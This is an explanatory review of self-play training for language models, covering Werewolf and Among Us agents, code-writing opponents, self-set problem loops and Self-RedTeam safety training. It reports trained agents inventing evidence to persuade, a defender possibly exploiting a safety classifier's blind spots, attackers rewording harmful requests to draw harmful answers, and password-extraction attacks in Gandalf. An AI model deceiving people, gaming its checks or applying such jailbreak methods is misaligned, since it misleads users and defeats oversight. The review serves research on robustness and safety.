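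Training removed much of the bias. The Doctor's best choice on the first night is to protect themselves, since anyone else might be a Werewolf. The trained agent did this 94% of the time, compared with 62% for the language model alone. As a Werewolf, the trained agent chose its first victim almost uniformly at random.

Xu and colleagues also trained a version through self-play, without the population. The table shows how often each version won against the population-trained agent.

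| Version | As the Villagers' side | As the Werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Language model chooses among its own suggestions | 23% | 61% |
| Network trained through self-play | 26% | 66% |
| Network trained against the population | 30% | 70% |

The population seems to account for about half of the network's benefit, but the evidence is weak. If each figure comes from 100 games, as in the paper's main tournament, the 4-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 6 points. Establishing a gap of that size would take roughly 1,000 games per version. The population-trained agent also had an advantage because it played against copies of itself, while the self-play agent played against an unfamiliar agent.

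### Tests with people

The researchers then recruited 160 people and varied who filled one of the seven seats. The table shows the win rate of the player in that seat, averaged over both sides.

| Player in the remaining seat | With six copies of the trained agent | With six people |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 42% | 42% |
| Trained agent | 50% | 52% |
| Person | 48% | 52% |

The agent had never trained with people, so matching them is better evidence of general skill than beating related programs. In games with people, its win rate was 10 percentage points higher than that of the language model alone, a difference of about twice the standard error for 200 games each. However, the participants were paid volunteers who spoke fluent English, not expert players. They knew which player was the AI, but each group played only ten games with it, which left little time to learn to exploit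 its habits. The self-play version did not take part, so these results cannot show whether the population helped the agent play with people.

The trained network also raised the win rates of language models it had not been trained with. When GPT-4 chose among its own suggestions, it won 23% of 100 games, compared with 35% when the network chose for it. With the much smaller LLaMA-7B, the win rate rose from 14% to 19%.

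### Grouping statements into strategies

A network that chooses among suggestions can't use a tactic that the language model never suggests. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, therefore trained the language model as well, in a repeated cycle:

1. The model, Llama 3 8B, plays Werewolf against itself and proposes several different statements whenever it speaks.
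2. A program converts each statement into a list of numbers and groups similar statements together. One group might contain false claims to be the Seer, and another might contain defences of a fellow Werewolf.
3. The program treats each group as a single move. This leaves a finite number of moves, so the researchers can use counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind the poker program Pluribus.
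4. The researchers fine-tune the model to prefer statements from the groups that this calculation favours. The new model then produces new statements, and the cycle starts again.

In step 3, each possible move a has a running total called its regret:

R_t(a) = R_{t−1}(a) + u(a) − u(σ)

Here u(σ) is the average score of the current strategy, and u(a) is the score the player would have earned by choosing a instead. If the current strategy averages 0.1 and accusing a particular player would have earned 0.4, the regret for that action rises by 0.3.

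Over three cycles, the model's win rate against its final version rose from 54% to 73% when it played the Werewolves and from 18% to 27% when it played the Villagers' side. Some of this improvement came from eliminating blunders. In the first cycle, one group of statements consisted of Werewolves admitting their role, and this group later disappeared.

The new agent's measured improvement over the 2023 agent was small. Against the new agent, the 2023 agent won 69% of games as the Werewolves and 25% on the Villagers' side, while copies of the new agent won 73% and 27% in the same roles. The reported uncertainties are around 10 percentage points, so the two agents may be equally strong.

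This method expands the list of strategies but not the range of opponents, because every training game is between copies of the current model. Even a perfect solution to the grouped game might fail against a statement that fits none of the groups. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a limited set of moves is open to this kind of attack, but they tested theirs against other Werewolf programs, none of which had trained to beat it.

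### Among Us: a frozen teammate and a trained imposter

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) did train such an opponent in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used a simplified version of the video game Among Us, in which four crewmates move between rooms and complete tasks while one imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote to eject a suspect. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting the imposter.

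A win at the end of the game says little about which messages helped. The researchers therefore rewarded each message separately. Before and after it, the program asks every living crewmate whom they would vote for and records the probability each gives to the true imposter. The speaker's reward is

r = B_after − B_before

where B is the sum of these probabilities. If three crewmates give the imposter 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 after it, B rises from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker earns 0.6. The crewmates also trained directly on the imposter's true identity to improve their guesses. Together, these signals doubled the win rate of crewmates that had trained only on the game's own rewards. Both signals require a simulator that knows who the imposter is. They also reward persuasion, not honesty, and the crewmates sometimes invented evidence against the imposter.

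When all the crewmates learned together, they found winning strategies that depended on everyone following the same convention. In one, they stayed silent during the discussion and voted out whoever spoke, which was always the imposter. They won nearly every game this way, but the strategy fails if the imposter knows about it or if one crewmate talks. Sarkar and colleagues prevented such conventions by freezing one crewmate during training so that it kept talking normally.

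Training then alternated between imposters learning to beat the latest crewmates and crewmates learning to beat the latest imposters. After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate against an imposter trained specifically to beat them settled at 51% to 56%, depending on the training run. The imposters learned to imitate how the crewmates talked and to accuse others, but this did not lower the crewmates' win rate much.

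This is much better evidence of robustness than a tournament against existing agents. However, the imposters used the same small, 1.5-billion-parameter model as the crewmates, and a penalty kept their messages close to the original model's language. A stronger language model or a person might come up with lies that these imposters could not.

### Writing the best response as a program

*Code-Space Response Oracles* introduces CSRO, a version of the general population method PSRO in which the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro writes each new policy as a Python program. This replaces training a neural network over millions of games.

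In each of 20 rounds, the language model receives the rules of the game and either the source code or a summary of the existing programs. It then writes a program to beat the equilibrium mixture of those programs. The simplest version of the method accepts this program as written. Another has the model revise the program up to ten times if it loses to the mixture. The most compute-intensive version uses AlphaEvolve, which revises many programs in parallel and keeps the most successful.

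The main test was rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 throws per match, which gives a program time to learn its opponent's habits. The researchers tested the final mixtures against 43 programs from past competitions, which had not been part of the training pool. They measured the average result and what they call population exploitability:

population exploitability(π) = − min over b of v(π, b)

Here v(π, b) is the average score of strategy π against program b, and b ranges over the 43 test programs. The result is the average number of points π loses per match to the most damaging program.

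| Agent | Average result | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| CSRO with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| CSRO with revisions, shown the code of five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| CSRO without revisions, shown summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| CSRO without revisions, shown nothing about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, playing directly | 193.2 | 67.2 |
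| Chinchilla 70B, playing directly | 201.0 | 45.8 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 |
| Q-learning | −0.5 | 8.6 |

The AlphaEvolve version had the lowest population exploitability of the CSRO variants. That estimate has an uncertainty of 20.3 points, though, so the version may be no better on this measure than the one with simple revisions, which won far more on average. The two language models that played directly did so by predicting the opponent's next move from the match history and choosing the move that beat it. They earned more than CSRO on average, but lost more to their worst opponent than the two best CSRO variants did.

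All the CSRO variants that saw their opponents did much better than conventional PSRO, which uses neural networks. But that was a weak baseline, since a program that chose at random would also have done far better, scoring about zero on both measures. Contextual regret minimisation, an agent that learned through self-play without a population, is a stronger baseline. It beat every CSRO variant in the table on both measures, so in this game a good learning rule helped more than a pool of varied opponents.

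### Showing the model more than one opponent

Variety did make a difference within CSRO. The equilibrium mixture often gave almost all its weight to the newest program, so a prompt that included only programs with enough weight might show the language model just one opponent, much as in plain self-play. With source code and revisions, this version had a population exploitability of 183.2, compared with 37.7 when the prompt always included the top five programs. The researchers suggest that a model that sees a single opponent writes a program that beats it but fails against others. But with summaries and revisions, the pattern reversed (137.0 for this version and 185.2 for the top five, with large uncertainties), so the benefit of showing five opponents is not consistent.

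### Why population exploitability can mislead

Population exploitability covers only 43 known opponents, so it can be far lower than true exploitability. The CSRO program with the highest average result uses 32 methods to predict the opponent's next move. It weights each method's vote by the fifth power of its recent score, so a method with twice the score of another has 32 times the weight. The program plays the move that beats the winning prediction and uses chance only to break ties.

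An opponent with a copy of this program could run it on the same history, predict most of its moves and win most of the 1,000 throws, but none of the 43 test programs had a copy. The test programs date from competitions around the year 2000, and the researchers acknowledge that Gemini's training data probably included strategies for this game. The programs were unseen in the sense that CSRO did not train against them, but Gemini may have known how such programs work.

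The researchers also tested CSRO on 100-hand matches of Leduc poker against only three opponents. One always called, one folded whenever it could, and one played an equilibrium strategy for the single-hand game. The AlphaEvolve version lost 4.4 chips per match to the equilibrium player, while conventional PSRO lost 58.4. As in Kuhn poker, an equilibrium player does not exploit many kinds of mistake, so the small loss does not show that CSRO was hard to exploit. Li and colleagues calculated exact exploitability in single-hand Leduc poker by following every branch of the game, which is impractical for 100 hands when players remember earlier ones.

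### Foundation Model Self-Play: one opponent or an archive

In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) compared different ways of storing programs that a language model writes for both sides of a game. The simplest method, which is closest to ordinary self-play, keeps one program per side. The language model receives both programs and the score, then revises each program in turn.

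The second method keeps every program that differs enough from earlier ones, however badly it plays. The third, quality-diversity self-play, also considers skill. If a new program is different enough, it joins the archive. Otherwise it competes with the most similar existing program, and the better of the two stays. A language model judges whether a program is different enough, so the researchers do not have to define in advance what counts as a different strategy.

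In Car Tag, a game in which one player chases another, both the single-program method and quality-diversity self-play produced better strategies than strong human designs. Dharna and colleagues found that quality-diversity self-play did best overall, but surpassing the human designs evidently did not require an archive. The language model had already learned many approaches from its training data, including tree search and reinforcement learning, and could switch between them without pressure from a population.

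In the second game, Gandalf, an attacker tries to make a language model reveal a secret password, while a defender adds protective code. The attacking programs broke through six increasingly strong defences, and the method could then write patches for the weaknesses it had found. A patch that stops a known attack may not stop a new variant, as happened with KataGo.

### Digital Red Queen: keeping every past opponent

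*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from MIT and Sakana AI, tested what a growing history of opponents adds. It used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and can overwrite one another's code. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash, for example by placing a fatal instruction in the cell an opponent is about to execute.

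Training begins with a single warrior, w₀. In round t, a language model repeatedly rewrites warriors to find

w_t = the warrior with the highest average fitness against w₀, w₁, …, w_{t−1}

All the earlier warriors take part, unchanged, in the same battle. During each round, the search also keeps warriors that differ in how many processes they start and how much memory they use, which gives it more starting points for later improvements.

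With only one round, each warrior trained against a single opponent. Together, the warriors from many such runs beat or tied with 283 of 294 human-written warriors, or 96%, but any single one beat only about 28%. A varied collection can contain an answer to almost every opponent even if no player in it is robust. A player could benefit from the collection only if it knew which opponent it was about to face.

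Over more rounds, individual warriors became better at beating human designs they had not trained against. Warriors from separate runs also began to behave more alike, which fits Czarnecki and colleagues' picture of games with fewer distinct styles at higher levels of skill. These results are good evidence that training against a history of opponents produces broader skill than training against one fixed opponent, but they do not separate the benefit of keeping old opponents from the benefit of training for more rounds.

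Keeping every opponent also makes each new one matter less. After 20 rounds, the latest warrior is one of about 20 in the battle, so a weakness exposed only by that warrior has a limited effect on fitness. AlphaStar's matchmaking addressed this by scheduling more games against the most difficult opponents.

### The price of variety and a cheap missing test

In Werewolf, adding the population took little more than writing six prompts. But the learning agent occupied only four of the seven seats, so each game provided less training data than in self-play, where it could learn from all seven. The population therefore improves training only if its benefit outweighs the loss of data.

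Writing strategies as programs produces variety with far fewer language model calls. With one first attempt and at most ten revisions in each of 20 rounds, CSRO needs at most 220 calls to write its programs, not counting summaries or repairs. A language model that plays rock-paper-scissors directly needs 1,000 calls for a single match. The finished programs also play each other quickly, which makes it easy to fill in the table of results. These savings depend on having a fast simulator and a strategy that fits into a short program. It would be much harder to write a program that could negotiate or answer accusations in Werewolf without calling a language model.

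None of the scores above for Werewolf, rock-paper-scissors or Core War was measured against an opponent trained against the finished agent. This test would be easy to run for CSRO, because each round already asks a language model to write a program that beats the current mixture. The researchers could freeze the final mixture, run one more round with more revisions allowed, and report how much the new program wins. That amount would be a lower bound on the mixture's exploitability.

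## R-Zero and Absolute Zero: models that set their own problems

CSRO and Digital Red Queen had language models write new opponents, but fixed game rules still determined the score of every match. Other researchers have tried self-play outside games, with one copy of a language model setting problems and another solving them. The setter can make the problems harder as the solver improves, but training also needs correct answers. Absolute Zero gets them by running code. R-Zero has no outside check and treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

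### Rewarding problems of the right difficulty

A solver learns nothing from a problem it always gets right or always gets wrong. If all ten attempts at a problem score 0, every score equals the group's average, so the weights do not change. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) calls this the "zero-reward barrier". If five attempts score 1 and five score 0, each is half a point from the average and contributes to the update.

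The setter therefore earns a "learnability" reward that depends on how often the solver succeeds. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use

reward = 1 − 2|p − ½|

where p is the solver's measured success rate. The reward is 1 − 2 × ½ = 0 when p is 0, 1 when p is 0.5, and 0 again when p is 1. Huang and colleagues justify the peak with a theoretical result: the distance between the solver's policy and the best one is at least proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at one half. But this is only a lower bound, so it doesn't prove that the solver learns fastest there.

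*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also gives the highest reward for problems that the solver gets right half the time. Two other systems favour problems that the solver rarely gets right: Absolute Zero (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and Self-play SWE-RL (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which trains software engineering agents.

| Success rate | R-Zero | SPICE | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL |
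|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.1 | −0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.8 |

It is unclear how much the choice of reward for the setter matters. When SPICE compared setter rewards in its own system, the solver averaged 44.9 on reasoning benchmarks with SPICE's reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 40.7 with Absolute Zero's. But when Wei and colleagues gave every valid bug the same reward, regardless of how often the solver fixed it, the results barely changed. They suggest that a success rate measured from a few attempts is too noisy for the setter to learn much from.

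### Absolute Zero: answers from running code

In Absolute Zero, a single model writes and solves small programming puzzles. As the setter, it writes a short program and an input. Python runs the program to get the output, and the system rejects the puzzle if the program crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs. The solver then has to supply one missing piece:

- the output, given the program and the input
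- an input that produces a given output
- the program, given a description and half of its input-output pairs, with the other half kept back as a test

Python can check all three kinds of answer. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, the setter's prompt contained samples of its own earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different.

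Training raised the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined average of coding and mathematics benchmarks, 1.8 points higher than the best similar model trained on human-written problems. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points and its coding score by 5.0, although it had practised only on code. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one.

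Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from ordinary training on human-written mathematics problems. The method seems to depend heavily on what the starting model can already do. The Qwen2.5 models' original training data may also have included some of the public mathematics benchmarks, which makes their large gains harder to interpret.

### R-Zero: answers by majority vote

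R-Zero trains two models in turn, a setter and a solver, which start as copies of the same base model. The setter trains while the solver is frozen, then writes 8,000 mathematics questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, which training treats as correct. R-Zero keeps only the questions for which three to seven of the ten answers match the label, then trains the solver to produce those labels.

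The p in R-Zero's formula therefore measures agreement among the solver's answers, not their correctness. Suppose the right answer is 12, but in ten attempts the solver answers 15 five times, 12 three times and 20 twice. The label is 15 and p is 0.5, so the question earns the highest reward and passes the filter. Training then makes the solver more likely to answer 15 and less likely to answer 12. If all ten attempts give the same wrong answer, the system discards the question as too easy, so training on it can't correct the error.

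Voting still helps because wrong answers tend to vary more than right ones. On a sample of first-round questions, single answers from the starting model were right 48% of the time, and the voted labels 79%. The vote thus gives the solver a better target than its typical answer, as search does for AlphaZero. But AlphaZero also learned from true game results, and R-Zero has nothing comparable.

Three rounds of *R-Zero* training raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 49.1 on mathematics benchmarks. The project page shows that 5.5 of these 6.5 points came in the first round. The paper's abstract also reports a gain of 7.54 on general reasoning, but that figure matches the rise in the project page's overall average, which includes mathematics. The paper's table of general benchmarks shows a rise of 4.8, from 26.3 to 31.2.

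### How the labels decayed

Huang and colleagues used two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini, to estimate how many of R-Zero's labels were correct. The last column shows the 4-billion-parameter solver's average mathematics score after each round.

| Round | Correct labels, by GPT-4o | Correct labels, by Gemini | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
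| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not reported | 42% | 46.5 |

Both judges can make mistakes, and their figures differ, but both sets of figures show a steep decline. One reason is that the questions became harder. Scored against GPT-4o's answers, the solver from round one got 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's.

The solver's scores eventually fell too. The 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round and the 4-billion-parameter model after three. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause, because the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its labels were correct, while the largest was still improving at 49%. This is not conclusive, since a small model may tolerate fewer errors. The researchers also suggest that a model trained only on its own output loses variety and amplifies its own biases.

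The problems can also become too similar. R-Zero groups questions with similar wording and lowers each one's reward by its group's share of the batch. If a fifth of the questions are near-copies of one another, each loses 0.2. Removing this penalty lowered the final mathematics average from 49.1 to 45.8. The penalty compares only wording, so it could miss a problem that is repeated in different words.

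R-Zero decayed faster when one model both set and solved the problems. This version's mathematics score peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of its labels were correct. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles but avoids this labelling problem because Python supplies the answers.

Even so, R-Zero can be useful preparation for training on human-labelled problems. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.0 after training on these problems alone, and 51.3 when two rounds of R-Zero came first. With three rounds first, it lost much of that gain and scored 49.6.

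### SPICE: answers from documents

An exact verifier prevents wrong labels, but it does not give the model new knowledge. Wei and colleagues compare Absolute Zero to a person who can interact only with a Python interpreter. That person could master the language but would never learn what is in real software projects. Liu and colleagues argue that in loops with no outside information, the setter and solver know the same things, so the setter has trouble finding real challenges and its questions become simpler and more repetitive.

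In SPICE, the setter reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the text. The solver must answer without access to the passage. An early setter used a passage about the solar system to write a question about the diameter of the Moon. A later one used the same passage to write a question about how far away a star must be for an alien moon to eclipse it perfectly, which requires reasoning about proportions.

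The researchers also reran the two earlier systems on Qwen3-4B-Base, using the same benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 |
| Questions from a fixed 32-billion-parameter model | 43.0 |
| SPICE | 44.9 |

SPICE raised the scores of four starting models by between 5.7 and 11.9 points. In a separate comparison, it scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them, so more than half of the improvement over the starting model did not depend on documents. The documents also don't guarantee correct answers, because the setter can misread a passage or write an ambiguous question and still earn the full reward if half of the solver's answers match its own.

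### Self-play SWE-RL: planting and repairing bugs

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei and colleagues apply the idea to real software. As the setter, the model explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and makes a change that breaks some of them. It also removes or weakens tests to hide the bug. The solver receives the broken project and the tests the setter removed, and has to make all the relevant tests pass.

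Several checks prevent invalid bugs and cheating. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, and some must fail once the bug is added. If the bug involves several files, restoring any one of them must make at least one failing test pass, which shows that each file's change contributes to the bug. Before scoring a repair, the system restores the original test files so the solver cannot succeed by editing them. It also deletes the project's version history, which would reveal the original code. When a repair fails, the system can turn the resulting code into a new problem.

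A 32-billion-parameter model gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems. It outperformed the same model trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests throughout training. It also outperformed a version trained only to repair bugs from earlier self-play runs, which suggests that a changing supply of bugs helps.

The setter still needed guidance from people. When simply told to introduce bugs, it made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Asking it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and having it sometimes undo past changes to the project worked best. The tests came from the original projects, so people still contributed to the verifier even though they labelled no problems.

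Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that language models still lacked convincing self-play. Absolute Zero and R-Zero had already appeared, but Self-play SWE-RL, published that December, is a stronger answer because it improved performance on practical work and outperformed training on human-written problems. It is still a partial answer, since the starting model had not yet been through reinforcement learning, and one training run with steady gains does not show that the process can continue for as long as AlphaZero's did.

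### How long the loops last, and attempts to extend them

Outside checks seem to help these loops keep improving for longer. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter solver peaked after 45 training steps, while SPICE kept improving through all 640 steps of its run. Absolute Zero's 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving on tasks like their training puzzles after 200 steps, although the 3-billion-parameter model had levelled off. A training step is not the same in each system, and none of these runs shows how far improvement could go.

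Some remedies add a little human guidance. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows R-Zero's setter a few human-written examples and selects problems of medium difficulty from both human and machine-made sets. Others try to improve the vote. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) lists weighted votes, agreement across transformed versions of a question, and guidance from a teacher model. Weighting votes or transforming questions may remove random errors, but only an outside source such as a teacher can correct a mistake the solver makes every time.

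*Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that use a search engine, and reports that they match or exceed strong agents trained on human-made questions. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* goes back to using a program as the only verifier. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the setter and solver.

Self-improving programs needed an outside check long before language models existed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) discusses EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

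### Why a setter is not an opponent

SPICE calls the relationship between setter and solver "adversarial yet symbiotic". The setter benefits when the solver sometimes fails but gets little or nothing when it always fails. By contrast, a zero-sum opponent that earned 1 for each of the solver's failures and 0 for each success would do best if the solver always failed. Its average reward would be 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate. Absolute Zero uses the same formula, except that the setter earns nothing when p = 0.

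This exception excludes the weaknesses most useful to an adaptive adversary. The cyclic attack beat KataGo in about 97% of games. If a setter had proposed that attack and KataGo had played eight games against it, there is about an 80% chance that KataGo would have lost all eight and the setter would have received no reward. R-Zero's formula would give an attack with that success rate a reward of only about 0.05.

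The exception makes sense for training, since the solver needs occasional successes to learn from. But a solver can then do well on the setter's problems and still have weaknesses that the setter was not rewarded for finding. The benchmark gains above don't rule this out, because a benchmark's questions are fixed rather than adapted to find the solver's failures.

A stricter test would freeze the solver and train a new setter with the full zero-sum reward, including at p = 0. Each problem would need a known solution, as in Absolute Zero's puzzles and Self-play SWE-RL's bugs. Otherwise, the setter could earn the highest reward by posing unsolvable problems.

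## Self-RedTeam: one model trained as attacker and defender

Self-RedTeam trains one language model as both an attacker, which rewords requests, and a defender, which answers them. The attacker earns full reward for a rewording that gets a harmful answer every time, whereas R-Zero's setter earns nothing for a problem that the solver always fails. Such consistent failures matter most in safety training because they reveal serious weaknesses. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents the method as an alternative to the usual cycle in which developers find attacks on a fixed model, retrain it, and start again.

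### One round of the game

Each round starts with a seed request from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Half the seeds are harmful, and the other half resemble them but are harmless. The model first plays the attacker and rewords the seed while keeping its intent. It then plays the defender, which sees only the reworded request. Each role writes out reasoning that the other can't read. Half the seeds go to the defender unchanged, so it also practises on plain requests.

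The simulator only has to pass one message from the attacker to the defender. The verifier is much harder to build, since no fixed rule can determine whether an answer is harmful. Liu and colleagues use WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier that predicts whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its answer is harmful, and another depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. The attacker's game reward is the negative of the defender's. The scores below use example values of 1 for harm and 0.5 for refusal.

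| Request | Defender's response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Harmless | Gives a safe answer | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +0.5 | −0.5 |

If every request were harmful, a defender that always refused would get the highest score, 1.5, without reading the requests. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, this defender averages 1.0, so it can score higher by learning to tell them apart. The attacker loses less when it makes a harmless request look suspicious enough that the defender refuses it.

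Both roles also earn a reward for separating their reasoning from their answer, and the attacker earns another for keeping a harmful seed harmful or a harmless seed harmless. As in SPIRAL, the training program adjusts rewards separately for each role. A run takes two to four hours on four H200 GPUs.

### Why an equilibrium defender is safe

Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the game, no request produces an unsafe answer once the two players have reached a Nash equilibrium. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, at least 0 for a safe one, and 0 for a refusal, because a refusal is safe but unhelpful. The proof is by contradiction.

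1. The attacker could send x every time, which would give the defender −1.
2. At equilibrium, the attacker cannot gain by changing its strategy. Its current strategy must therefore already hold the defender to −1.
3. The defender could refuse every request and score 0, whatever the attacker sends.
4. The defender would therefore gain by changing its strategy alone, which is impossible at equilibrium.

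So no such request exists. The argument needs only one safe option that never scores below zero, and refusal provides it.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object in *MAGIC* that the guarantee covers only the average answer to each request. Suppose the defender answers a request x helpfully (+1) 60% of the time and unsafely (−1) 40% of the time, for an average of +0.2. If the defender averages only 0 on some other request, the attacker has no reason to send x, and the defender loses nothing by sometimes answering x unsafely. The two strategies can therefore be in equilibrium.

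Wen and colleagues instead require the defender to respond as well as possible to every request, including those the attacker never sends. The 60/40 mixture does not meet this requirement, because always giving the helpful answer would score higher. Every answer the defender might give must score at least as high as a refusal. This guarantee is stronger, but its proof does not use the attacker's strategy. It applies to a defender that has already found the best answer to every possible request, and the attacker's role in training is to choose which requests the defender practises on.

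### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem counts an answer as safe if the classifier, WildGuard, scores it as safe. If WildGuard misses a harmful answer, the defender earns the reward for a safe one and the attacker loses points. The attacker therefore has no incentive to find WildGuard's blind spots, and more training could teach the defender to exploit them.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the gains came only from overfitting to one classifier by training a model with Qwen3Guard and scoring it with WildGuard. This model did better than the WildGuard-trained model on 8 of 11 safety measures, so overfitting to one classifier does not account for all of the gains. Both classifiers could still miss the same harmful answers.

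The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100% during training. But that rate measures how the defender did against its own attacker, which may have stopped finding the weaknesses that remained.

The additional rewards for format and intent also make the actual game not exactly zero-sum. Liu and colleagues respond that these rewards can be treated as constraints on the players' strategies. The game within those constraints is still zero-sum, and large enough penalties for breaking them would bring the solution close to that game's equilibrium. However, the guarantee then covers only attackers that obey the constraints, and a real attacker does not have to.

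The constraints also create a gap in the proof. Liu and colleagues' example of a valid defender is one that does not refuse harmless requests, which rules out the always-refusing defender in step 3. A defender that refuses harmful requests and safely answers harmless ones could replace it, but the proof would have to assume that such a defender exists.

### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which was "abliterated", meaning that other developers had removed most of its tendency to refuse. The 14 benchmarks were 11 fixed sets of requests and three automated attack programs. In the table, attack success is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

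| Starting model | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, disguised requests | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.2% → 0.5% | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.7% → 0.2% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.2% → 0.0% | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% → 0.3% | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 55.3% → 1.9% | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% |

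The paper reports a cut in attack success of up to 95%. This matches the result for Llama on plain requests, where attack success fell from 6.3% to 0.3%, but Llama already refused most of those requests. On disguised requests, attack success against Llama fell by 68%, and the three Qwen models still gave harmful answers to between 37% and 54% of them.

These models also trained to imitate their own original answers to ordinary requests. Without this training, self-play made Qwen2.5 14B safer but worse at conversation. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding the imitation training raised the score to 38.1%, but it also raised the success rate of attacks that used disguised requests from 27.2% to 37.2%.

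### Training only one side

Liu and colleagues first tested whether both roles need to learn by training an attacker against a fixed defender. Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse than this attacker's, as measured by similarity in meaning. Much of the gap arose because attacker-only training reduced diversity. Self-play increased it by only about 4% compared with the untrained model.

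The researchers also used GPT-4o to sort about 250 attacks from each method into 35 known types. The most common type in each set made up 86% of the attacks from attacker-only training and 30% of those from self-play. A fixed defender lets the attacker repeat whatever works, as the fixed opponents did in SPIRAL's experiments.

Comparing self-play with training only the defender on a fixed set of requests is a closer test of whether self-play makes a model safer. The next table shows the self-play results minus the defender-only results, in percentage points. Both methods include the imitation training. Negative numbers in the first four columns mean that self-play was safer.

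| Starting model | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −11.6 | −5.5 | −1.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −7.7 | −2.3 | +0.2 | +0.8 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −13.3 | −4.2 | −2.0 | +0.2 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.5 | −0.8 | +0.7 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | −19.2 | −11.3 | −3.9 | −5.6 | −8.8 |

Self-play's advantage was largest on WildJailbreak, the dataset that also supplied the training seeds. On DAN, a collection of attacks written by internet users, self-play did slightly worse for four of the five models. It also made every model refuse harmless requests more often.

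Another weakness of the comparison is that the defender-only model may never have practised on disguised requests, since the paper describes the training set as plain requests only. Some of self-play's advantage could come from seeing disguised requests, whether or not the attacker adapts. Testing this requires a baseline whose attacker rewords requests but does not learn, and later work included one.

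### MAGIC and AdvGame: separate attackers

Using one model for both roles saves memory. Liu and colleagues also wanted to see whether a model could find and correct its own weaknesses. But the roles can interfere with each other. When Llama 3.1 8B played the attacker, it refused to reword about 25% of the requests, while the Qwen models refused about 0.1%. The finished defender has also learned to write attacks, so Liu and colleagues recommend adding safeguards before deploying it.

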